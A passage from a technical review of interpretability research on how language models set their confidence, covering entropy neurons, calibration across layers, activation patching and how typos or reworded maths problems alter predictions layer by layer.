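Fine-tuning itself may be part of the explanation. In GPT-2 XL, the largest version, entropy was 2.396 nats in the original model, 2.358 in the fine-tuned control and 2.381 in the model without LayerNorm, so fine-tuning alone lowered entropy more than fine-tuning and removing LayerNorm together. Baroni and colleagues call XL an exception because ablating its top three neurons made it more confident. But the drop in entropy in GPT-2 Medium means that it became more confident too, so it is unclear how XL differed.

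Normalisation also limits confidence in a simpler way, by capping the size of the logits. Without it, GPT-2 XL failed badly on three of 10,000 text samples, with a loss of more than a million nats on some tokens. These samples contained characters or combinations missing from the fine-tuning data. Entropy neurons may therefore be only one of several ways normalisation prevents overconfidence.

In these models, a neuron can also lose its effect without its weights changing. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* finds that base models and their post-trained versions have largely the same entropy neurons, with very similar weights, and concludes that these neurons can't explain why the two kinds of model differ in confidence. But it compares weights, and post-training could change how active the neurons are without changing the weights that identify them. Comparing their activations on the same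 text, or ablating them in both models, would be a stronger test.

### Calibration error rises and falls in the late layers

Entropy neurons act at the very end of the network, but calibration can change over several layers. *Calibration Across Layers* (Joshi, Ahmad and Modi, 2025) applied the normalised logit lens to multiple-choice questions from MMLU. It measured accuracy, expected calibration error and maximum calibration error at each layer. Maximum calibration error is the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any confidence bin.

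In Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, accuracy stayed near chance until layer 22 and levelled off around layer 26. Both calibration errors then rose, peaked near layer 28, and fell by the last layer, 31, while accuracy barely changed. Calibration errors rose and fell in a similar way in the late layers of three other 32-layer models.

| Model | Accuracy starts to rise | Accuracy levels off | Calibration error rises | Calibration error falls |
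|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 22 | 25–26 | 26–28 | 29–31 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 | 17 | 25–28 | 28–31 |
| Mistral 7B | 16–17 | 24 | 24–28 | 28–31 |
| Llama 2 7B | 24 | 27 | 25–27 | 28–31 |

Joshi and colleagues call the fall a "confidence correction phase", in which the model adjusts after settling on an answer and becoming overconfident. The pattern is less clear in Llama 2, where calibration error rises while accuracy is still improving. It is also hard to isolate on the four other datasets they tried, mostly because accuracy kept rising through the late layers or stayed low.

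Calling this a "correction" may also overstate it. Training rewards good probabilities only at the output, so the distribution that a lens reads at layer 28 doesn't need to be calibrated, and the high error there may just be a stage in the computation. Still, different lenses agree best in the last few layers, so the pattern is unlikely to come entirely from the lens.

To see whether the null space was responsible, Joshi and colleagues removed the weakest 5%, 10% or 15% of directions from Phi-2's unembedding. Accuracy hardly changed, and calibration fluctuated with no consistent trend. They take this to suggest that the null space has only a supporting role. However, removing these directions from the unembedding doesn't disable entropy neurons. The residual-stream vector keeps its full length, so the normalisation still shrinks the logits. A proper test of the mechanism would remove those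 directions from the vector before the normalisation.

### The calibration direction in Phi-2

Joshi and colleagues then looked for a direction in the residual stream that controls calibration. If $A_i$ is the residual stream after layer $i$, they take the change made by each of the last three layers, scale it to length one and average the results:

$$\hat c = \frac13\sum_{i=29}^{31}\frac{A_i - A_{i-1}}{\lVert A_i - A_{i-1}\rVert}.$$

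An appendix describes the method differently, saying that the direction came from linear probes trained to follow calibration error. The intervention adds a multiple of the direction to the residual stream as the model runs:

$$A_i' = A_i + \eta\,\hat c, \qquad \eta > 0.$$

In Phi-2, this lowered both calibration errors without reducing accuracy. A direction computed from humanities questions also worked on the other MMLU subjects and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The paper shows the improvement only as curves and gives no value for $\eta$, so the size of the effect and the strength of the intervention are hard to judge. Similar directions gave inconsistent results in Mistral 7B and both Llama models, even though all three had the late fall in calibration error.

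The direction isn't confined to the null space, which suggests that it isn't just another description of the entropy neurons. But Joshi and colleagues don't compare it with a random vector of the same length. Any addition that lengthens the residual stream vector without favouring particular tokens will lower confidence through the normalisation, and lowering confidence improves calibration in an overconfident model. Without that comparison, the result is only weak evidence that Phi-2 has a special direction for calibration.

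Verbal confidence may depend on a different, wider set of components. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated verbal confidence in two 3-billion-parameter models to MLP blocks and attention heads in the middle and late layers.

### Curvature in the middle layers

Confidence is also related to how the residual stream changes from one token to the next. King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026), in *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, treat the vectors at successive token positions in one layer as points on a path. Unlike the trajectories described earlier, this path runs along the text and not up through the layers. If $x_k$ is the vector at position $k$ and $v_k = x_{k+1} - x_k$ is the step to the next position, the bend in the path is the angle between neighbouring steps:

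$$c_k = \arccos\left(\frac{v_{k+1}\cdot v_k}{\lVert v_{k+1}\rVert\,\lVert v_k\rVert}\right).$$

Three points on a straight line give an angle of 0 degrees, and a right-angled turn gives 90. The researchers average the three most recent angles, which cover the last five tokens. They hypothesize that a straight path is easier to extend, so the model should be more certain about the next token.

In GPT-2 XL and Pythia 2.8B, paths were straightest in the middle layers, where greater curvature correlated with higher output entropy. The correlation peaked at only about 0.15, so curvature explained at most roughly 2% of the variation in entropy. Curvature still predicted entropy better in those layers than the length of the vectors or the distance between them. In Pythia, the correlation was weak at the start of training and strengthened sharply about 0.7% of the way through.

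King and colleagues then changed the curvature directly. At layer 21 of 48 in GPT-2 XL and layer 11 of 32 in Pythia, they nudged one token's vector by a fifth of the distance to the next token's vector. They did this 300 times for each token. Nudges in random directions changed the curvature but had no reliable effect on entropy. Nudges along the directions in which the model's vectors vary most overall had no reliable effect on entropy either. Entropy rose and fell with curvature only when the nudges were along the path's recent steps, and the relationship was strongest when the nudges stayed in the plane of the last two steps.

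This is evidence that the recent path in the middle layers affects confidence, but it doesn't isolate curvature as the cause. A nudge within that plane also changes the distance and direction the vector has moved, and either could affect the prediction. The random nudges rule out the simpler explanation that any change in curvature is enough to affect confidence.

A training experiment produced small effects in the same direction. King and colleagues trained 12-layer GPT-2 models on 100 million tokens with an added penalty on curvature in layers 7 and 8. These models had lower entropy than ordinary ones on all three test datasets, with similar loss. Rewarding curvature instead raised entropy on two of the three. King and colleagues did not test whether straighter paths improve calibration, and lower entropy would worsen the calibration of an overconfident model.

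The relationship reversed in the late layers of Pythia 2.8B, where nudges that increased curvature along the path tended to lower entropy. These nudges also scrambled the token ranking, which nudges in the middle layers had mostly preserved. King and colleagues consider the reversal hard to interpret because the nudges may have disrupted the prediction itself instead of adjusting the model's confidence in it.

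## How do activation patching and causal tracing locate a cause?

The experiments above, which switch off a neuron or nudge a vector, show that part of a network can change the model's confidence, but not that the same part is responsible when a typo in the prompt changes it. Activation patching tests this more directly by copying an activation from the model's run on one prompt into its run on a slightly different prompt. If this also carries over the difference in output, that activation probably helps transmit the effect of the changed words to the answer.

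### The procedure

Researchers call the prompt that produces the behaviour of interest the clean prompt and the altered one the corrupted prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, give the example of "The Eiffel Tower is in" (Paris) and "The Colosseum is in" (Rome). The experiment has five steps:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store its activations at every layer and token position.
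2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one activation with its stored clean value, for example the layer 10 MLP's output at the last token of the landmark's name. The later layers then compute from the altered value.
4. Measure how the output differs from the output in step 2, for example how far "Paris" has gained on "Rome".
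5. Undo the replacement, and repeat steps 3 and 4 for every other layer and position.

The resulting map shows the layers and positions where a clean activation makes the most difference. To study a typo, a researcher can use the correctly spelled prompt as the clean one and the misspelled prompt as the corrupted one.

Ablation is less selective than patching because it can disturb everything a vector encodes at once. The vector at "Colosseum", for example, may encode that the text is in English, that it concerns a place, and which place it is. Patching changes only what differs between the two runs, so the second prompt determines what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that pairing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" isolates the landmark, while pairing it with an Italian translation isolates the language.

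This selectivity also limits the method. Patching an entropy neuron that is equally active on the correct and misspelled prompts will have no effect, even if the neuron strongly affects the model's confidence on both. Patching can therefore explain a change in confidence while missing much of what sets the overall level.

### Sufficient and necessary activations

The steps above restore clean activations in a corrupted run, which tests whether an activation is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. Heimersheim and Nanda call this "denoising". They call the reverse "noising": inserting corrupted activations into a clean run to test whether the original activation was necessary. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, uses the same terms.

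The two tests can give opposite results. Suppose that components A and B both feed into the output.

| How the output depends on A and B | Restore clean A alone | Insert corrupted A alone |
|---|---|---|
| It needs both | No effect | Behaviour breaks |
| Either is enough | Behaviour returns | No effect |

Restoration can also hide earlier steps. In a made-up example from Heimersheim and Nanda, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer uses both words to predict "Prize". Restoring the neuron's clean output brings back "Prize" without restoring the head, because that output already includes the head's effect from the clean run. Restoring the head alone doesn't bring back "Prize" if the corrupted prompt has also replaced "Peace". Inserting corrupted activations into the clean run shows that the head and the neuron are both necessary.

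The necessity test can miss components too, because some networks have backup heads that become more active when another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backups restored about 70% of the lost effect, so the test would measure only about 30% of the original head's effect.

### From gender bias to factual recall

Patching grew out of causal mediation analysis, a statistical method that separates the routes by which a cause produces an effect. For instance, a drug might act on a disease directly but also give patients headaches, and the aspirin they take for the headaches might affect the disease too. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied the method to language models by treating neurons and attention heads as intermediate steps between input and output, as the aspirin is between the drug and the disease.

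Vig and colleagues studied gender bias, mainly in GPT-2. In their worked example, the model continues "The nurse said that" with "she" 22.4% of the time and "he" 3.1%. Changing "nurse" to "man" moves these figures to 2.4% and 31.5%, so the ratio of "he" to "she" rises from 0.14 to 13.1. To measure how much of the change passes through one neuron, they kept the word "nurse" but set the neuron to the value it would have had for "man". The resulting change in the ratio is the neuron's indirect effect.

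The attention-head experiments used sentences in which a pronoun changed gender. Changing 10 of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them. The first six heads the search picked were in layers 4 and 5.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to find where a model recalls facts. (Some authors now use the name for activation patching in general.) They took 1,000 prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, such as "The Space Needle is located in the city of". They added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings, rather than writing a second prompt. This lowered the average probability of the correct next token from 27.0% to 8.5%. They then restored one clean residual-stream vector at a time.

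Restoration worked well in two regions. One was the last token of the prompt in the late layers, as expected, since the model computes its prediction from there. The other was the last token of the subject in the middle layers. The effect there peaked at layer 15 of 48, where restoring a single vector raised the probability by an average of 8.7 percentage points according to the main text, though the appendix implies about 6.5.

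To find out what wrote this information, Meng and colleagues restored MLP and attention outputs separately. Restoring a single output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs raised the probability by up to 6.6 percentage points, and restoring attention outputs raised it by only 1.6. They also restored a residual-stream vector while keeping the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring the vector at the lowest layers then lost its effect, which suggests that the information had to pass through later MLPs.

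They concluded that middle-layer MLPs recall facts as the model processes the last token of the subject, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. The pattern was similar in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion). Some prompts didn't fit the pattern. When the model named the maker of "Windows Media Player", for example, the decisive token was "Windows" rather than the last token, "Player".

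A causal trace also doesn't show which weights store a fact. Activation patching identifies where information starts to affect the output during a run, but that point may only collect or pass on what other components computed. *Weight Patching* (2026) makes this distinction and therefore proposes a separate test that intervenes on the weights.

### Measuring recovery

Recovery is the share of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs that a patch closes. For any outcome measure $m$,

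$$R = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

A recovery of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean value. In Meng and colleagues' experiment, the gap was 18.6 points, so a gain of 8.7 points is a recovery of about 0.47.

The formula also works with entropy. If the clean run has an entropy of 0.5 nats, the corrupted run 1.5 and the patched run 0.7, then

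$$R = \frac{0.7 - 1.5}{0.5 - 1.5} = 0.8.$$

Entropy doesn't depend on which token is most likely, so the patched model may be just as sure of a wrong answer. The 80% figure therefore doesn't show that the patch restored 80% of the model's original confidence. The table shows two patches that produce the same entropy in a model with a five-token vocabulary, where "Paris" is the clean answer and "Rome" is the most likely token in the corrupted run.

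| Run | Paris | Rome | Each of the other three | Entropy (nats) | Logit of Paris minus Rome | JSD from clean run (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.890 | 0.0275 | 0.0275 | 0.50 | 3.48 | 0 |
| Corrupted | 0.150 | 0.400 | 0.150 | 1.50 | −0.98 | 0.313 |
| Patch A | 0.828 | 0.043 | 0.043 | 0.70 | 2.96 | 0.004 |
| Patch B | 0.043 | 0.828 | 0.043 | 0.70 | −2.96 | 0.474 |

Both patches have an entropy recovery of 0.8, but patch A restores the clean prediction while patch B raises the probability of "Rome". The logit difference distinguishes them, with a recovery of 0.88 for A and −0.44 for B. The JSD does too, because patch B moved the output further from the clean run than the corruption had.

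The logit difference can also mislead. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* describes a case where it is $x$ in the clean run and $-x$ in the corrupted run. A patch that makes every token equally likely brings the difference to zero, which counts as 50% recovery even though the patch has only destroyed the prediction. Entropy would show this because it would be at its maximum. JSD measures how far the output is from the clean run's, but not whether the remaining difference is in confidence or content. Studies that patch for confidence should therefore report entropy and at least one of the other two metrics.

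Recovery can fall below 0 or exceed 1, and extreme values often come from a small denominator. If the clean entropy is 0.95 nats, the corrupted entropy 1.00 and the patched entropy 0.90, recovery is 2, although the patch moved entropy by only 0.1 nats. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) removes prompt pairs with a small gap between the clean and corrupted outcomes before computing recovery, which left 229 of 256 pairs in one test. With entropy as the outcome, this filter would also discard every typo that changed the answer but left the model equally confident, so those cases need the logit difference or JSD instead.

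### Choices that shape the experiment

Researchers can corrupt the input with random noise or use a replacement prompt. Noise requires no second prompt, but it has to be strong. When Meng and colleagues reduced it to one standard deviation, the model's predictions barely worsened, leaving little to restore. Strong noise produces embeddings that did not occur in training, so the model's later layers may behave abnormally. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing the key words with similar ones where possible and using noise only as a fallback. They also advise corrupting different words in turn, because the choice of words determines which information the experiment traces. For research on typos and paraphrases, the perturbed prompt is the natural replacement, because the researcher wants to explain its effect.

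The measured effect of a patch depends on whether the researcher uses probability or logit difference. Adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability from 0.1% to 0.7%, or from 30% to 76%, depending on where it started. A component can therefore look decisive only because other components had already raised the answer's probability. Probability also can't fall below zero, so if corruption has nearly eliminated the right answer, a component that works against it will show little effect. The logit difference avoids both problems and is close to additive across components, but the researcher has to choose a rival token. Entropy, like probability, isn't additive, so the entropy effects of separate patches may not add up to the effect of making them all together.

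Restoring several neighbouring layers at once (a window) can reveal a computation that they share, as it did for Meng and colleagues. It also keeps corrupted information from re-entering between the restored layers. Plots usually show the result at the window's middle layer, but the effect comes from restoring the whole window, so a peak at layer 17 with a window of ten doesn't mean that layer 17 is responsible. Zhang and Nanda suggest starting with single layers and using windows only if the effects are too small to see.

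A residual-stream vector contains everything earlier layers have written at that position, so patching it shows where the relevant information is but not what put it there. At the last position and last layer, recovery is complete by construction, and Kumaran and colleagues treat near-full recovery there as expected in their patching study of verbal confidence. Patching one attention head or MLP block is more specific, but the effect may be too small to detect if many components contribute. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with the residual stream and then moving to smaller parts.

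Patching one component affects everything downstream of it. Suppose an attention head makes a prediction more confident, and an entropy neuron responds to the head's output by reducing that confidence. Ordinary patching of the two components can't distinguish this case from one where the head acts only through the neuron. Path patching can, because it sends the patched value to one chosen component while the others still receive the original. This distinction matters when studying confidence because a component that produces an answer and one that adjusts its certainty may respond to the same signal.

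These choices affect the result as well as its precision. Zhang and Nanda found that different corruption methods could identify different components for the same task.

### When the prompts have different numbers of tokens

Patching by position assumes that each token position plays the same role in both prompts. Northeastern University's *Week 5*, a set of course notes on causal methods, gives "France" and "Germany" as a good pair, and "France" and "The United States of America" as a bad one because their lengths differ. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) uses corrupted prompts with the same number of tokens as the originals.

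Typos often break this rule. Suppose a tokeniser treats "capital" as one token but splits "captial" into three. Every later word moves two places to the right, so copying position by position would put one word's vector in another word's position. The output might change a great deal, but only because of this mismatch.

One solution is to use only typos that preserve the token count, so that token positions line up between the two prompts. But this excludes the misspellings that disrupt tokenisation most, which may also affect confidence most. Another solution is to match tokens by role. For a single misspelled word, the last piece of "captial" could be paired with "capital", and each later word with its counterpart. In models such as GPT-2, which add a position vector to each token, the paired activations would still carry different information about position.

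Paraphrases are harder to align because words may change order or disappear. Often the only clear match is the final token, from which the model predicts the answer. Patching there can show the layer by which the effect of the rewording has reached that token, but not which words caused it. Adding noise to the original prompt avoids the alignment problem, but it no longer tests the effect of the typo or paraphrase.

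Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) offer a partial solution in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*. They divide each prompt into spans by role, so that "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject, and add up the effects within each span. They can then combine prompts of different lengths without averaging over unrelated positions, where positive and negative effects could cancel. Their method aligns different examples in a dataset, but it doesn't determine which vector to copy when a word has one token in the clean prompt and three in the corrupted one.

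### Attribution patching

Patching needs a separate run for every site. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers of 25 attention heads, so testing each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) calculates that Chinchilla, Google DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, has 2.7 billion neuron sites on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once with gradients. The gradient of the outcome $m$ with respect to an activation $a$ describes how $m$ responds to a very small change in $a$. Nanda multiplies it by the full change that a patch would make:

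$$m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}} \approx (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{\text{corrupted run}}.$$

If a patch would change an activation's two components by 0.5 and −1, and the gradients are 0.4 and 0.1, the estimate is $0.5 \times 0.4 - 1 \times 0.1 = 0.1$. The method needs one forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass to compute the gradients. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to roughly four forward passes, and the GPT-2 XL example needs about 30,000 times less compute.

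The estimate assumes that the outcome changes linearly as the activation moves from its corrupted value to its clean one. In GPT-2 Small, Nanda found the estimate accurate enough for the outputs of attention heads but poor for whole residual-stream vectors and the first MLP block, where a patch makes a much larger change. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), the estimates for connections between components explained only 27% of the variance in the true patching effects and were, on average, about twice as large as the true effects.

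Because of such errors, Kramár and colleagues use the method only to shortlist components, and then actually patch the top candidates. This exposes false positives but not the components that the estimate missed. They identify two common causes of misses. First, if an attention head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, a small change has almost no effect, so the gradient is near zero even when the full patch would redirect the head. Second, a component's direct effect on the output can nearly cancel its effect through later layers, so a small error in either makes the estimate far too low. Their improved version recalculates the attention weights exactly and repeats the estimate with the gradient through each layer removed in turn.

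Entropy creates a similar blind spot at the output. Its gradient with respect to the logit of token $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_i} = -p_i(\ln p_i + H).$$

When a model divides its probability evenly among several tokens, $\ln p_i = -H$ for each of them, and the gradient of the entropy is zero. If a typo leaves a model split equally between "Paris" and "Rome", attribution patching on entropy estimates no effect for any component, even one whose clean activation would make the model favor one city. The gradient of the logit difference doesn't vanish when the two probabilities are equal.

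*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) uses a more accurate variant based on integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several points between the two runs. Most of those points would lie away from the even split, so this variant should suit entropy better, though it needs a few more passes.

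## What happens across the layers when the input is perturbed?

Activation patching requires two runs on prompts that differ in a controlled way. Comparing those runs at each layer before patching can show where a typo or a rewording starts to change the prediction. The difference in entropy at each layer is the most direct comparison of confidence, but none of the main studies of perturbed inputs reports it. The closest study measures the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between the two runs at every layer. The others track the probability of a particular word, the distance between internal vectors or the likelihood of a text, all of which can change while entropy stays the same.

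### Comparing a clean run with a perturbed one

Suppose a lens reads the distribution $p_\ell$ after layer $\ell$ of the clean run and $q_\ell$ after the same layer of the perturbed run, both at the position where the model is about to answer. Three measurements compare them:

$$E_\ell = H(q_\ell) - H(p_\ell), \qquad \Delta_\ell = \mathrm{JSD}(p_\ell, q_\ell), \qquad \ell_0 = \min\{\ell : \text{the top tokens of } p_\ell \text{ and } q_\ell \text{ differ}\}.$$

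The entropy difference $E_\ell$ is positive where the perturbation makes the prediction less confident. The divergence $\Delta_\ell$ is positive wherever the two distributions differ at all. The first divergence layer $\ell_0$ is the earliest layer at which the most probable token differs between the two runs. The table gives a worked example for a three-layer model with a four-token vocabulary.

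| Layer | Clean run | Perturbed run | Entropy difference (nats) | JSD (nats) | Same top token? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 2 | (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.39 | 0.046 | Yes |
| 3 | (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1) | 0 | 0.253 | No |

At layer 2, the perturbed run favors the same token as the clean run but is less confident in it. At layer 3, it is as confident as the clean run, but in a different token. Someone looking only at entropy would think the model had recovered from the perturbation. The first divergence layer is 3, so this measure does not capture the loss of confidence at layer 2.

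Han and colleagues add a summary measure, the Cascading Amplification Index (CAI). It is the share of steps, from the first divergence layer to the last layer $L$, at which the JSD rises:

$$\mathrm{CAI} = \frac{1}{L-\ell_0}\sum_{\ell=\ell_0}^{L-1}\mathbf{1}[\Delta_{\ell+1} > \Delta_\ell].$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If the JSDs from the first divergence onward are 0.02, 0.05, 0.04, 0.10 and 0.30, three of the four steps are rises, so the index is 0.75. The index ignores the size of the rises, so very different paths can have the same score.

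| JSD from the first divergence layer to the last | Rises | CAI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02, 0.05, 0.04, 0.10, 0.30 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| 0.020, 0.021, 0.020, 0.021, 0.022 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| 0.30, 0.31, 0.05, 0.06, 0.07 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |

The perturbation hardly grows in the second path, and the network removes most of its effect in the third. The index is also undefined for a pair whose top tokens never differ.

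### Reworded maths problems

Han and colleagues tested these measures on 677 pairs of problems from GSM8K. In 341 pairs they replaced the characters' names, and in 336 they changed the format of the numbers, for example from "60%" to "60 percent". Neither change affects the correct answer. They counted a flip when a model solved the original problem but not the reworded one.

| Model | Flip rate, all pairs | New names | New number formats |
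|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 45.1% | 27.3% | 63.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 33.5% | 23.5% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% | 18.2% | 39.6% |

These rates are surprisingly high. They seem to be shares of all pairs, including those where the model got the original wrong, because 45.1% of 677 is 305, the number of flipped Mistral cases in the paper's repair tests. If so, in the pairs with number changes, Mistral must have solved at least 63.1% of the originals and at most 36.9% of the reworded versions. In a separate study, *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) measured only 59.6% accuracy for a later version of the same model on unaltered GSM8K problems. Han and colleagues don't report accuracy on the two versions separately, so it is hard to rule out a fault in how they marked the answers. They also don't count cases where the rewording turned a wrong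 answer into a right one. If those were common too, the flips would indicate general instability more than harm from the rewording.

They then applied the logit lens at the answer position and compared flipped pairs with the rest.

| Model | First divergence layer, flipped | First divergence layer, others | CAI, flipped | CAI, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 9.1 | 11.6 | 0.616 | 0.545 |
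| Llama 3 8B | 13.0 | 14.7 | 0.548 | 0.511 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2 | 19.5 | 0.500 | 0.472 |

In all three models, flipped pairs diverged about two layers earlier than stable pairs, and their JSD rose at slightly more of the later steps. The differences are statistically significant, but neither measure predicts flips well. The AUROC of the index was 0.679 in Mistral, 0.593 in Llama and 0.560 in Qwen. For the first divergence layer, it was 0.579, 0.540 and 0.605, in the same order. Even the highest AUROC, 0.679, means ranking a flipped pair above a stable one only about two times in three.

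The paper also gives effect sizes, but two of them don't match its AUROCs. In four of the six comparisons, the effect size is twice the AUROC minus one, as expected for a standard rank-based measure. The other two, for the first divergence layer in Llama and Qwen, are 0.451 and 0.395, which would correspond to AUROCs of about 0.73 and 0.70. Llama's p-value of 0.021 fits the weaker result better.

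The size of the divergence may be more informative than the number of rises. In Mistral, the average JSD of flipped pairs was about 1.7 times that of stable pairs at layer 4 and 9.9 times at the last layer. Han and colleagues call this growth cascading amplification, though some of it is expected because pairs with different answers usually have different output distributions. They don't report how well the JSD at the last layer alone predicts flips, which would be the natural baseline for the index.

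Normalisation could affect the index too. If the code omits it, as the paper's formula does, both distributions would sharpen as the vectors grow. The JSD between two sharp distributions with different top tokens is larger than between two flat ones, so some of the rises would come from vector length. Because this would affect flipped and stable pairs alike, it can't easily explain the gap between them, but it may help explain why the JSD rises at about half of the steps even in stable pairs.

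### Patching, ablation and repair

Han and colleagues tested whether the failures depend on particular layers, using the first 60 flipped cases for each model. They replaced the perturbed problem's vectors with the original's, one layer at a time, at the token positions where the two problems differed. This restored the correct answer in 43 cases in Llama, 3 in Mistral and none in Qwen. They also tried ablation, setting the output of one attention or MLP block to zero and checking whether the answer became correct.

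| Model | Patching | Ablating attention | Ablating an MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 43 of 60 | High (count unclear) | 46 of 60 |
| Mistral 7B | 3 of 60 | 27 of 60 | 21 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 of 60 | 24 of 60 | 29 of 60 |

Ablating an MLP corrected 29 Qwen cases, while patching corrected none. This is strange, because patching supplies information from a run that reached the right answer, while ablation only removes the MLP's contribution. Han and colleagues conclude that Qwen's failures are "entangled" across many layers and components.

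A simpler explanation is that some of the ablation successes are luck. A case counts as recovered if ablation works at any layer, and Qwen has 28 layers, so each case gets 28 attempts per type of component. On average, ablating an MLP worked at 2.15 layers per case, or about 8% of attempts. If a model is close to the boundary between a right and a wrong answer, almost any disturbance might push it across. Labiosa and colleagues saw something like this in the larger Qwen2.5-14B, where patching in random noise corrected 20.5% of failures. Running the same ablations on problems the model had solved would show how often they turn a right answer into a wrong one.

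Patching, by contrast, can fail for technical reasons. Labiosa and colleagues checked for this by patching in the clean vectors at every layer at once, which should correct nearly every failure. It corrected 90% in Llama 3 8B, but 67% in Qwen2.5-7B and at most 65% in Mistral 7B. Han and colleagues found almost no recovery in Qwen and Mistral, and these lower rates suggest that some of the contrast with Llama comes from the patching procedure. However, the two studies used different perturbations and different versions of Mistral, and a maximum of about two-thirds can't by itself explain almost no recovery. Han and colleagues don't report an all-layer control.

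Changing the numbers also changes the token count, so a replaced vector may not line up with its counterpart. If one model's tokeniser splits the new format into more tokens than another's, patching could fail more often in that model even if both models process the problem the same way.

The contrast between Llama and the other models is much too large to be due to chance, even with only 60 cases. The finer distinctions are less certain. Han and colleagues call a model's failures "localised" if patching recovers more than half of them. If it recovers less than a tenth, they call the failures "distributed" when ablating attention works more often than ablating MLPs, and "entangled" when ablating MLPs works more often. Mistral and Qwen therefore fall into different categories because of differences of six and five cases out of 60. The first 60 flips may also be unrepresentative, since the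 researchers didn't choose them at random.

They tested the categories by trying to repair the failures. One method, a steering vector, adds the average difference between the original and reworded runs back into the residual stream. Another method fine-tunes a few layers identified in the earlier tests.

| Model | Category | Steering | Fine-tuning selected layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Localised | 27 of 222 (12.2%) | 25 of 222 (11.3%) |
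| Qwen2.5-7B | Entangled | 14 of 195 (7.2%) | 14 of 195 (7.2%) |
| Mistral 7B | Distributed | 16 of 305 (5.2%) | 15 of 305 (4.9%) |

A third method, which edits the weights of an MLP directly, reduced Qwen's correct answers by two and left many of its outputs malformed. The order of the steering results fits the prediction that localised failures are easiest to repair. By a standard test for two proportions, the gap between Llama and Mistral is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004), but the gap between Llama and Qwen could be (p = 0.09). There is only one model in each category, so any other difference between the models could produce the same order. The repairs left about 88% of Llama's failures in place, whereas patching had corrected 72% of the cases tested, but patching used vectors from the correct run on the same problem, which would not be available in normal use.

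### Measuring the distance between vectors

Labiosa and colleagues compare the two runs without a lens. At each layer, they average the residual-stream vectors over all token positions and compute

$$\mathrm{LRD}_\ell = 1 - \cos\bigl(\bar h_\ell^{\text{clean}},\, \bar h_\ell^{\text{perturbed}}\bigr),$$

where LRD stands for layer-wise representation divergence. It is 0 if the two averages point in the same direction and 1 if they are perpendicular. Averaging avoids the need to match individual tokens, which typos often split. The researchers used six perturbations, including typos, scanning errors, random capitals and homophones, on five models of 3.8 to 9 billion parameters.

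In Phi-3.5 and Gemma 2 9B, the divergence was large in the first layers, and later layers removed 21% to 60% of it. In Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, the divergence started small and grew with depth, except that these models removed 35% to 40% of the divergence caused by homophones. The late growth was stronger in larger models. In the Qwen2.5 family, the average divergence in the deepest third of the layers was 1.59 times that in the shallowest third at 1.5 billion parameters, 2.90 times at 7 billion and 4.10 times at 14 billion.

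Labiosa and colleagues found that models in which the divergence grows do not always give more wrong answers. With three further kinds of typo, the final divergence was about five times as large in Llama 3 8B as in Phi-3.5, but Llama kept 87% to 90% of its correct answers while Phi-3.5 kept only 60% to 72%. Within Phi-3.5, the divergence did help separate the problems the model failed from those it still solved, but only in the later layers. There was almost no separation in the first 15 layers for most perturbations, and it was greatest at layers 28 to 32.

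Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, try to connect distance to the output mathematically. They put the same questions into 12 differently worded templates and tested models of up to 4 billion parameters. If $h$ is the vector at some layer for one wording and $h + \Delta h$ for another, then for small changes the difference in the log-probability of the correct answer $y$ satisfies

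$$|\Delta \ln p(y)| \;\lesssim\; \lVert \nabla_h \ln p(y)\rVert \cdot \lVert \Delta h\rVert.$$

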